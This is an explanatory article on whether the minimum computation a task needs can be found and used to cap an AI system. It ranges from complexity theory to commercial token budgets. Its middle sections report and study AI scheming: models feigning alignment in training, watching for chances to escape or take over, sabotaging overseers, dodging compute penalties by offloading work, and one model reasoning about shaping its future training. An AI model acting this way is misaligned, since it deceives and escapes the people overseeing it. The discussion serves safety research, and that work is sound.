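# Can the minimum computation a task requires be determined, so that it can be capped?

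## What does it mean to give a task a compute budget?

A compute budget, or cap, is a limit on how much computation a system may use for one task. The limit can be a number of arithmetic operations, a running time, a number of tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) or a sum of money. Ordinary software has such limits too. For example, a web server cancels a request that takes too long. A stricter idea, of interest mainly to people who work on AI safety, is to give a system only as much computation as its task needs, so that none is left over for other purposes. Setting such a cap requires a figure for how much computation the task needs.

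In computer science, a task (textbooks usually call it a "problem") is a family of questions of one kind, such as multiplying two whole numbers. A single question from the family, such as 23 × 41, is an instance. Larger instances usually take more computation, so computer scientists express the amount of computation in terms of the instance's size, n. For multiplication, n is the number of digits in each number.

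### The cost of a run, a program and a task

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For 23 × 41, that means four single-digit multiplications (2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1), plus some additions and shifts. Those four multiplications measure the compute used by one run, meaning one program working on one instance. For two n-digit numbers, the method takes n² single-digit multiplications, and this formula gives the program's compute use at every size.

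In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that uses fewer multiplications than the school method. For 23 × 41, both methods multiply the tens digits, 2 × 4 = 8, and the units digits, 3 × 1 = 3. The school method then works out 2 × 1 and 3 × 4 separately, although only their sum matters. Karatsuba's method finds that sum with one multiplication, (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25, and then subtracts the 8 and the 3 to get 14. The answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943, reached with three multiplications instead of four.

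The trick removes only one multiplication in four, but the reduction compounds because it also works for multiplying the halves of a long number, and the halves of those halves. Multiplying two numbers with 2^k digits therefore takes 3^k single-digit multiplications, compared with 4^k by the school method.

| Digits in each number | School method | Karatsuba's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
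| 8 | 64 | 27 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 729 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |

These counts leave out additions, and Karatsuba's method needs more of them at each step. On short numbers, the extra additions can make it the slower of the two methods.

A task's minimum computation is the least computation used by any program that solves it on a stated kind of machine, including programs nobody has written yet, so neither column gives the minimum for multiplication. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had conjectured that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n² for any method. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow, and Karatsuba refuted it within a week. A budget for 1,024-digit numbers based on the school method would have allowed almost 18 times as many single-digit multiplications as Karatsuba's method uses. A method that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971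 becomes faster than Karatsuba's somewhere beyond 10,000 to 100,000 digits.

The minimum computation for a task has to be the least used by any program that solves the whole task. A minimum for a single instance would be meaningless, because a program that only prints "943" gets 23 × 41 right without multiplying anything.

### Upper and lower bounds

Any method that works gives an upper bound on the computation a task requires, which is an amount known to be enough. A lower bound is an amount that no method can go below. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they must hold for every possible program, but there is an easy one for multiplying two n-digit numbers. If neither number is zero, changing any digit of either one changes the product, so a correct program has to read all 2n digits. This takes at least 2n steps on a machine that reads one digit at a time.

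Computer scientists usually compare such costs by how fast they grow. For large enough n, a cost that is O(n²) stays below some fixed multiple of n², and a cost that is Ω(n) stays above some fixed multiple of n. The school method is O(n²), and Karatsuba's is O(n^1.585), where the exponent is the logarithm of 3 to base 2. The argument about reading the digits gives a lower bound of Ω(n), so these bounds alone place the true cost somewhere between n and n^1.585.

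Sometimes the bounds match, and computer scientists then call the method asymptotically optimal. But the notation leaves out the constant factor, which you need to set a cap. A method that takes 5n steps and another that takes 500n are both O(n), but a budget of 50n steps lets the first finish and stops the second a tenth of the way through.

### Units that disagree

Counting operations ignores the order in which they happen. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, use two standard measures to account for it. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. For example, adding eight numbers always takes seven additions. Adding them one after another gives a depth of seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in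 pairs, gives a depth of three, so a machine that can do four additions at once finishes in three steps. Theorists use equivalent measures for circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logic gates. Circuit size is the number of gates, and circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

A task's minimum running time depends on its depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, because adding processors can't shorten that chain. With enough processors, a task can involve much more work, meaning more total operations, without taking longer. A ten-second cap therefore permits far more operations in a data centre than on a laptop.

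For language models, the usual unit is the token. A typical model produces text through repeated forward passes. In each pass, a neural network processes the text so far through its layers and predicts the next token, which the system adds to the text before running the network again. The amount of arithmetic in a pass depends mostly on the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that engineers still use: about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text.

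So the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger model, Pro, which uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and a smaller one, Flash, which uses 13 billion. By the rule of thumb, generating 1,000 tokens takes about 98 trillion operations with Pro and 26 trillion with Flash. A cap of 1,000 tokens would let both models finish, but a cap of 50 trillion operations would let Flash finish and stop Pro about halfway through.

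The ratio is not fixed either. At each new token the model also compares that token with the earlier ones, a step known as attention, and the longer the text, the more there is to compare. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, writes out the count for a standard design. Generating n tokens after a prompt of T tokens takes

2pn + 4Ld(nT + n(n − 1)/2)

operations, where p is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and d the width of each layer; a smaller term covers the final choice of token. The n(n − 1)/2 means that an answer twice as long costs more than twice as much. Newer designs trim this part of the bill. When the text is a million tokens long, *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cost of one token at 27% of the older DeepSeek-V3.2's for Pro and 10% for Flash. At that length Pro costs 2.7 times as much per token as Flash, where the rule of thumb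 alone would give nearly 3.8.

A budget set in money also depends on the price per token, which each company sets for itself. The AI company Anthropic tells users of its Claude models that a difficult task often costs less to complete with a frontier model than with a smaller model that struggles with it, even though the frontier model's price per token is higher. Anthropic has an interest in giving this advice because it sells the more expensive models, but the claim holds whenever the smaller model needs enough extra tokens to outweigh its lower price.

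### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

A model can answer at once or write out intermediate steps first. The text of those steps is called its chain of thought, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. Each token requires another forward pass and becomes input for the passes that follow, so a longer chain of thought gives the model more computation and a longer sequence of dependent steps. According to OpenAI, its models may use a few hundred reasoning tokens on a simple problem and tens of thousands on a complex one. The company does not show these tokens to developers but bills them as output. In a sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of the same guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens.

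The usual way to limit this is an effort setting. In the Claude app, users can pick a level from low to max, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Developers can send the same setting with each request. OpenAI has a similar scale, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thinking levels" for Gemini models, most of which offer low, medium and high.

An effort level influences how much a model reasons but does not cap it. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. The amount of reasoning also varies by model, so "high" on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces a different amount from "high" on Claude Sonnet 5. Developers can't turn reasoning off on several current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude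 Opus 5.5. The two Claude models also return an error if developers try to set an exact number of reasoning tokens.

Developers can set an exact limit on total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer. Generation stops when the output reaches that limit. Google notes that this cutoff does not change how the model allocates its reasoning, so a model can use all its tokens before it writes any of the answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer until developers learn how many tokens a given kind of prompt requires.

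For longer jobs, in which a model searches the web or runs code over many requests, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model a running count of the tokens left for the whole job, which the model uses to pace its work. The limit is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the job or stop early with a partial result.

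Anthropic also offers an enforced cap in dollars. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates it on an agent instructed to research a software market and write a brief. With a $0.10 cap, the agent stopped after 11 tool calls, having spent $0.12 and written nothing. It exceeded the cap because the platform checks the total only between requests. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent finished the brief for $1.83. The $0.10 cap was deliberately low, but no one could have predicted from the instructions that the brief would cost $1.83.

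Researchers who run open models on their own machines can set an exact limit on reasoning alone. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images, sound and video, 13 of the 21 open models had a reasoning mode. With that mode on, each of the 13 wrote one chain of thought per question, up to 2,048 tokens long, without being told of any budget. The researchers cut the text after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, added the marker that ends a thought, and recorded the model's answer. For some models, including Qwen3.8-27B, cutting at zero gave accuracy 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points lower on images and video than switching the reasoning mode off. Neither setting generates any reasoning tokens, but the slight difference between their prompts was enough to change the accuracy. Through a commercial service, a budget of zero may have no effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026)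 requested no reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, but the models reasoned anyway.

An operator can use any of these controls without knowing the minimum computation a task requires. Capping the task at that minimum would require three conditions. First, the task must have a minimum, and not every task does. Second, someone must be able to find it as a number for a stated machine and instance size, because a growth rate is not enough. Third, the meter must count all the work. A limit of 1,000 tokens fails the third condition if the operator can swap DeepSeek's smaller model for its larger one, and it also leaves out the computation used to train either model.

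## Why would anyone cap a system at the least a task needs?

Most people who limit an AI system's computation want to control costs. They seldom need a tight limit for that, because customers pay only for the tokens a model uses. Avilla's agent spent $1.83 under a $5.00 cap, and the brief would not have been more expensive under a $50 cap. A limit at several times the usual cost is enough to stop a runaway job.

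The argument for capping a system at the minimum comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that an advanced system might pursue goals its developers never intended. Pursuing any goal takes computation. Suppose the best possible program needs 1,000 operations for every instance of a task. Under a cap of 1,200, a program could finish the task and still have 200 operations for something else, such as planning how to get around its operators. Under a cap of 1,000, a program that uses 50 operations on something else has only 950 left, which is too few to finish the task. So a correct answer under that cap means that the system used all its operations on the task.

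Real systems are rarely close to as efficient as the best possible program. Even DeepSeek's smaller model, Flash, uses about 26 billion operations per token, so a cap at the true minimum for 23 × 41 would stop it before it wrote anything. A more practical target is the least computation a particular system needs to succeed. That figure is easier to find, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a system always uses 50 operations pursuing its own goals before it starts work, the lowest cap at which it succeeds will still allow those 50.

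### The least powerful genie

A 2015 forum post, *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, proposes limiting a system's intelligence by limiting its computing power. Its author notes that operators can slow a system's processors or shrink its memory, but that nobody knows how much computing power a hard problem needs or how much is dangerous. The simplest answer is to run the system repeatedly, with more computing power each time, until it solves the problem. The author preferred to add a penalty on computing power to the system's objective, so that it has a reason to use as little as it can.

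The post's example is a request for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. A system that maximises its chance of success might keep planning until that chance reached 99.99%, adding spare paperclips in case some went missing and sensors to recheck the count. The author would instead score the system on how quickly it finds a plan with a 90% chance of success, as judged by a separate AI that only makes predictions. Once it has such a plan, it stops. This works only for tasks with a threshold for success, which rules out "as many paperclips as possible".

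One reader asked why plans that take less computation to find should be any safer. The author replied that a less powerful intelligence could have come up with the same plans, and that such intelligences are less of a threat. That answer is fair for elaborate plans, such as inventing new technology, but weaker for crude ones, since a plan to steal a lorryload of paperclips may take no longer to find than a plan to buy one. The author accepted that the method doesn't guarantee safety and that the system would still look for loopholes in its task.

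The author worried that the system might submit, as its "plan", a copy of its own source code with the penalty removed. Doing so would take very little computation. The suggested remedies were to deny the system access to its code and to penalise long plans.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes the same difficulty in more general terms. A mild optimiser, told to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops. Giving a system a modest goal is not enough to make it stop there. If the system scores 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance, and the system can always do more to raise the odds. If any plan with a chance above 0.95 is acceptable, the system no longer needs to do more, but it could still choose a plan that does far more, such as building a second system that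 optimises as hard as it can. That plan might take the first system little effort.

The entry's most promising candidate is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of expected outcomes instead of going for the best one. Its main advantage, according to Arbital, is that unlike a system that accepts anything above a threshold, it is not indifferent between staying as it is and building something stronger. But it would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes when those are very unlikely to begin with.

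Delegation is a particular problem for a compute cap because the cap covers only metered computation. A system can move work to where it isn't metered by renting a second machine or writing a program for its user to run later. A penalty on metered computation gives the system an incentive to do this.

### Removing spare capacity during development

A developer can also apply the pressure while building the system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of separate services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than one general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines a service as delivering bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

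Drexler argues that optimising a system for one task removes its ability to do others, just as designing a car for racing makes it useless as a bus. An efficient translation system, he says, will never plan a vehicle's path, because that ability would use resources without improving its translations. Developers can strengthen this effect by penalising computation during optimisation more heavily than its real cost would justify. Drexler says the optimised components of such systems will have no computing time to spare for anything else, including plans for world domination.

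Drexler acknowledged that a trained service might perform tasks its developers don't know about. He claimed only that those tasks would not both take a lot of computation and be irrelevant to the service's purpose, so irrelevant tasks that take little computation could remain. The industry has also moved away from the arrangement he described. Companies now sell general models that use the same parameters to translate, write code and plan routes, so one system keeps many abilities that any single request does not need.

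### What scheming would cost

How cheap the unwanted computation would be matters a great deal here. The fullest discussion concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training or under supervision so that it can pursue other goals later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examined the "speed argument", according to which training should tend to select against schemers because they have to do reasoning that other models can skip. He described three kinds:

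- **Deciding to play along.** The model has to work out that doing well in training will serve a goal that lies beyond it.
- **Watching for an opening.** It has to check, often and accurately, whether it could now escape or seize control, while its overseers may be staging false opportunities to catch it.
- **Early undermining.** It may also sabotage its overseers before any escape, for example by hiding backdoors in code or doing deliberately poor safety research. Then it has to cover its tracks as well. This part is optional.

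Carlsmith thought deciding to play along was probably easy. Watching for an opening seemed harder to him, at least for models only somewhat better than humans. He compared it to timing a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick you into one. A model that waits too long gives people time to improve their safety measures, and one that spends too much effort checking does worse at its assigned work, which training will penalize. Undermining is harder still, just as a spy in the Manhattan Project would have found it easier to fake loyalty than to sabotage the bomb.

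The underlying idea is that deception generally takes more work than honesty. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can remember it, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. But deception takes less extra work when the deceiver is much more capable than the people it deceives, as when an adult plays a bluffing game with children.

Carlsmith also roughly estimated the first of these burdens. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, all before the model starts its assigned work, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

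He weighed this against the possibility that scheming saves parameters. A schemer will do well in training whatever its final goal is, so training could produce one whose goal is very simple to represent. Carlsmith assumed that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. A saving of that size would have to outweigh a 0.1% loss in computation, which he thought unlikely. But the two percentages measure different things, and the factor of 1,000 between them doesn't settle how much each affects which model training produces.

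Carlsmith called the calculation "very initial and hazy". The ten steps might run in parallel with useful work and so cause no delay. A model with memory could also reach the decision once and store it, although it would still have to keep watching for an opportunity. And training has to be very sensitive to respond to a difference of 0.1%. Carlsmith thought other factors could easily mask such a difference, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning or how early the developers stop training. His best guess was that the loss of speed outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but he found neither consideration strong.

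If scheming adds on the order of 0.1% to the computation a task needs, a cap would have to be very precise to exclude it. For a job that needs 10,000 steps, a budget of 10,010 would leave room for Carlsmith's ten steps of scheming. Commercial limits are far less precise. Avilla's $0.10 cap let through $0.12, an overshoot of 20%.

It may be easier to increase the effort that scheming takes. Along with time pressure and limited access to computation, Carlsmith listed more sophisticated traps, which a schemer would need more reasoning to detect, and requiring models to plan in writing that people can read. Tighter limits during training also have a drawback, since some of them come close to using less capable models, though he granted that this would help prevent scheming too.

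### Reasoning models have room to spare

Carlsmith's example was a network that answers in a single pass, without the extra serial steps that a chain of thought provides. The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) applies his argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. According to the post, such models know a lot about AI training and have enough spare computation to think about takeover plans, yet their chains of thought in ordinary training show no sign of scheming.

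The author doubts that scheming's extra computation explains this. The post proposes starting with a model that writes a short scheming passage at the beginning of its chain of thought, then giving it about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had, with a mild penalty on length. The author put the probability that the scheming would survive at 75%. Removing a 20-token passage from a 10,000-token chain of thought would shorten it by only 0.2%, so the penalty would barely change. Reinforcement learning can also reward only the answers a model produces, and a model that nearly always opens with the passage produces few answers without it.

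The author instead credits the human text that models learn from before reinforcement learning begins. Few people in that text work hard at mathematics problems as part of a secret plan, so a model that reasons in a human-like way is unlikely to do so either. A model also uses the same parameters for short answers and long reasoning, so good behaviour in one is more likely to carry over to the other. Most of the training teaches the model better ways to solve problems, and the author sees little in current rewards that would favour a schemer. Because of these considerations, the author now puts the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers at about 15%, down from about 25%.

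More recent observations support the doubt about speed costs but make the absence of scheming less reassuring. OpenAI found that, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that, in tests that never mentioned training, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models, which is closer to Carlsmith's first kind of reasoning. In their examples it seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so this was not scheming, but a model with bad goals could reason the same way.

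Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, a penalty on computation might not remove it, because reasoning about what earns a reward can increase the reward by more than the penalty reduces it.

### Could the smallest program have goals of its own?

These arguments all concern systems with more computation than the task needs. A cap at the exact minimum would let only the programs that use the least computation finish, so its value for safety depends on what those programs are like. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano (2018) considered this case in terms of circuits and asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". He meant an optimiser with goals of its own, which solves the problem only because doing so currently serves those goals and might stop under other conditions.

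Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't contain a daemon, because a daemon has to work out whether it should solve the problem well. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates and uses 50 of them to decide "yes". Someone could replace those 50 gates with a fixed "yes" and get a circuit of about 950 gates that solves the problem equally well and can never decide to stop solving it well. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest. As in the earlier argument about spare computation, the circuit contained a part it didn't need, in this case the daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate.

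He offered this as an intuition and said that terms such as "daemon" and "optimisation" still needed better definitions. The natural way to prove it would be to give a recipe that takes any daemon and produces a smaller circuit for the same problem. The 50 gates might sit together in a neat circuit, but they might also be tangled up with the other parts. In the extreme case, the circuit can be cryptographically obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that no efficient procedure can separate its parts. No efficient recipe could then find the smaller circuit, even if one exists. Someone trimming an existing program to reach the minimum could get stuck for the same reason.

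Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit that solves a task can still behave deceptively. He assumed that, for some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit that solves them does machine learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. A plausible example of such a set is "classify this image according to this training data", with different data for each task. He also assumed that, for at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy.

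Hubinger then combined the tasks into one. Each run of the combined task stays within one of the original tasks. A circuit reaches the required average score on the combined task exactly when it does so on the original set, so the smallest circuit that reaches it is the same for both. The first premise implies that this circuit searches for policies, and the second implies that it sometimes finds and runs a deceptive one. The whole circuit, including the search, must be small, but the quickest search need not find the quickest policy. A policy that wastes some computation on deception can still be the easiest to find.

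A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception. It would still work if "deceptive" were replaced throughout by "prints the number 7". It also doesn't need the assumption about search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The converse is trivial, since one task is also a set, so the two claims are equivalent, but the proof doesn't show that either is true. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than he had presented it, and said he had included the details about search to make the premises plausible. The argument therefore depends on how plausible those premises are.

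Another commenter disputed the first premise, asking why the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could have the right one built in, if it contains no unnecessary computation. People use machine learning because they can't write the direct solution themselves, but that doesn't limit what the smallest circuit can contain. Hubinger replied that built-in solutions take up gates too. A table of answers may well be the smallest circuit for a few problems, but the table grows with every problem added, while one learning procedure can handle them all. The commenter conceded that a table would fail on an unlimited range of inputs but still expected a collection of good direct methods to beat learning, though neither side had a proof.

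Hubinger concluded that penalising computation might be part of a solution to deception but can't be all of it. A cap set at the exact minimum must still allow whatever the method that uses the least computation needs. If that method, for a broad task, is to train a new model on the spot, the cap must allow enough computation to train and run that model. The cap would leave no computation for other work, but someone would still have to examine the new model to learn whether its behaviour was benign.

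## Does every task have a minimum, and could a procedure find it?

Printing a stored answer, such as "943" for 23 × 41, also works for any task with a finite number of instances, because a program can store every answer in a table and look up the one it needs.

For products of two numbers with up to three digits each, the table has one million entries (1,000 × 1,000). Each entry has at most six digits, so the table fits easily on a phone. To multiply 412 by 305, the program reads the six digits, goes to row 412,305 and copies out the answer. For numbers with up to ten digits, the table has 10^20 entries and would fill roughly 830 exabytes (830 billion gigabytes). Nobody could build it, but an idealised machine that can jump straight to any row would need only about 20 steps to read the question and 20 to write the answer. If we measure only running time, the minimum for any finite task is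 therefore about the time needed to read the question and write the answer.

Unlike running time, circuit size includes the size of a lookup table, because a circuit needs gates to store the answers. Every finite task has a smallest circuit, because at least one circuit solves it and the number of gates is a whole number, which can't keep decreasing forever.

### Charging for the length of the program

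Another way to stop a table from looking free is to count the length of the program along with its running time. Leonid Levin's Kt complexity does this for a string of symbols x. If a program of length |p| bits prints x in t steps, its score is

|p| + log₂ t,

and Kt(x) is the lowest score of any program that prints x. Take the million-entry multiplication table, written as one string of about 20 million bits. A program that contains the whole string and prints it scores a little over 20,000,000. A program that works out each product in turn might be 2,000 bits long and take 100 million steps. The logarithm of 100 million is about 27, so this program scores about 2,027.

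Doubling the running time or making the program one bit longer adds one to the score. This weighting makes sense when searching for the program, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try.

Under Kt complexity, a program that stores a long table scores high, but one that stores a short answer still scores low. The number 943 takes ten bits in binary, so no method of calculating it can score much lower than a program that just prints it. The answer to a yes-or-no question takes only one bit to store.

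Charles Bennett set out the idea of logical depth in 1988. In one version, a string's depth is the least time any program takes to print it, counting only programs within a small number of bits of the shortest one. That excludes a program that contains the whole multiplication table, so the table's depth reflects the work of multiplying. A random string has little depth, because the shortest program for it contains the string and simply prints it. A short string such as "943" also has little depth. No procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program for every string, or the logical depth of every string.

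Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe designed instance complexity for single questions. A question's instance complexity is the length of the shortest program that answers it correctly and, for every other question, either answers correctly or prints "don't know", always within a fixed time limit. They defined it for yes-or-no tasks, but multiplication can illustrate it. A program that always prints "943" is right about 23 × 41 but doesn't qualify, because it is wrong about 23 × 42. A program that prints "943" for 23 × 41 and "don't know" for everything else qualifies, but it has to contain the numbers 23 and 41. With two 1,000-digit numbers, storing the question alone takes over 6,600 bits. A 2,000-bit program that can multiply any two numbers is shorter, and it qualifies if it meets the time limit.

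These definitions explain why a stored answer seems like cheating, but they don't supply a cap. Instance complexity is a number of bits, and Kt combines bits with steps. All three definitions also depend on the programming language. Switching languages can change the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits, and in a Kt score a difference of 100 bits counts as much as a 2^100-fold difference in running time.

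### Tasks with no fastest program

Some tasks, such as multiplying whole numbers of any length, have infinitely many instances, so no finite table can cover them. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some of these tasks, no program's computation grows the most slowly as the inputs get longer.

His speedup theorem works for any computable amount of speedup, however large. Suppose the chosen speedup is exponential. Then there is a yes-or-no task such that, for every program that solves it in T(n) steps, another program solves it in T′(n) steps, with

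2^T′(n) ≤ T(n)

for all n beyond some point. Where the first program takes 2^1,000 steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so can every program after it.

The improvements never run out because each one may start at a larger n. For example, program k in a series could have a running time equal to a tower of n − k twos, where a tower of three is 2^(2^2). Each program's running time would then be the base-2 logarithm of the previous program's.

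| Size n | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 2^65,536 | 65,536 | 16 |

At n = 6, only a few more improvements are possible. But whichever program you choose, a later one is exponentially faster on all large enough instances. The later programs in Blum's construction store more and more facts about small cases, so they too use lookup tables. Although these faster programs exist, Blum showed in 1971 that no procedure can take any program for such a task and produce a significantly faster one.

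Blum built his task to have this property, and the theorem doesn't imply that sorting or multiplication has it. In one technical sense, almost all computable yes-or-no tasks can be sped up this way, but most of them are tasks nobody would want to solve.

A milder version could occur in ordinary mathematics. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch considered multiplying two n × n matrices, which are grids of numbers. There might be a series of methods that take about n^2.1 operations, then n^2.01, then n^2.001 and so on, each faster than the last for large enough n, with no best exponent. Gasarch thought this unlikely. A month later, according to his *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions,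 need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. That rules out such a series for arithmetic circuits, but nobody has proved the same for circuits made of logic gates.

Even when the growth rate is settled, the exact number of steps may have no minimum. The standard theoretical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. If a Turing machine with at least two tapes solves a task in f(n) steps, then for any c another one solves it in at most

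f(n)/c + 2n + 3

steps. With c = 10, a machine that takes a million steps on a 1,000-symbol input gives way to one that takes at most 102,003.

The faster machine packs several of the old symbols into one new symbol, so each step does more. In the usual construction, six new steps do the work of m old ones, where m is the number of symbols packed together. A tenfold speedup needs m to be at least 60. If the old machine used three symbols, the new one needs about 4 × 10^28 symbols. A real processor handles a fixed number of bits at a time, so its designers can't keep packing more into each step. A minimum number of steps is meaningful only for a machine whose basic step stays fixed.

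### Tasks with a floor

Some tasks provably can't be sped up beyond a certain point. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of this result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It implies, for example, that some task can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in n².

The proof constructs such a task. Each instance is the text of a program, n characters long. The correct answer is "no" if the program, run on its own text, answers "yes" within n^2.5 steps, and "yes" otherwise. Running the program step by step to find out involves some overhead, but n³ steps are enough once n is large.

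Suppose a program Q solves this task in n² steps and is run on its own text. Since n² is less than n^2.5, the run finishes, and the correct answer is by definition the opposite of Q's answer, so Q is wrong about this instance. If Q takes 50n² steps instead, adding comments to its text until it is longer than 2,500 characters makes 50n² less than n^2.5, and the same argument applies.

With a more careful choice of limits, the same argument gives tasks whose floor is very close to the time a known program takes. So not every task can be sped up endlessly. But these floors are growth rates, and the tasks are as artificial as Blum's. The theorem doesn't give the floor for a task chosen in advance, although researchers can sometimes transfer a floor to a more natural task by showing that the natural task is at least as hard.

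A higher cap does not always let a system solve more tasks. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that for some time limits t(n), raising the limit to 2^t(n) adds no new tasks, a result called the gap theorem. It doesn't conflict with the hierarchy theorem, because no program can compute these limits within a comparable amount of time, and nobody would choose one as a budget. Raising an ordinary limit such as n² or 2^n far enough does allow more tasks.

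### A search that nearly matches the best program

For many tasks, an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, for example, but checking that it equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. In 1973 Levin described a single method, now called universal search, that solves every task of this kind almost as fast as the best program for that task, ignoring a constant factor.

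The search works in rounds, running all possible programs and checking whatever they print. In round k, it runs every program that is l bits long, for each l up to k, for 2^(k − l) steps. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. In round 11, both get twice as many. Shorter programs get more time, but every program eventually gets as much as it needs. No program in the programming language can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total for round k to at most 2^k steps, not counting bookkeeping.

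Suppose the best program is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 (2^10) steps, including the check. It finishes in round 30, and all the rounds through that one take fewer than 2^31 steps in total. That limit is about two million times the number of steps the program takes alone. The round number, 30, is 20 + log₂ 1,024, the same sum as in a Kt score, which is why Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the time.

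The factor of two million depends on the program's length, not on the number being factored. So as the numbers get longer, the search's running time grows no faster than the best program's. This also rules out Blum's exponential speedups for tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any given program for such a task, so no program can be exponentially faster than it on all large instances.

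In practice, the factor makes the method useless. A program of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits long, and 2^8,000 is a number with 2,409 digits.

A larger problem for anyone setting a cap is that the instructions for universal search, which fit on a page, include no formula for how long it will run. The number of steps it takes to factor one 50-digit number doesn't limit how many it will take to factor the next. If an instance has no solution, the search never stops.

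*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by Gasarch's co-author on the blog, Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. It is easy to check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all groups of 300. A fast method for the general task, with groups and networks of any size, exists if and only if P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no tasks that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no tasks for which some program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time.

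Universal search finds such groups in polynomial time whenever they exist if and only if P = NP, which was still an open question as of December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but points out that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including a neural network with any possible setting of its weights. People have had a nearly optimal program for the task since 1973 but still don't know whether its running time is polynomial.

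The same thing has happened with a practical algorithm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for finding the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns, given the cost of each possible link. They proved that its running time is within a constant factor of the minimum, but they could not state how that minimum grows with the size of the network. They could prove this without knowing the minimum because their method finds the best procedure for very small networks by brute force and then uses it on pieces of the large one.

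### Finding the smallest circuit

Finite tasks avoid the difficulty with growth rates, and each has a smallest circuit. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is the task of finding that circuit's size. The input is the full truth table of a yes-or-no function and a number s, and the answer is "yes" if some circuit with at most s gates computes the function.

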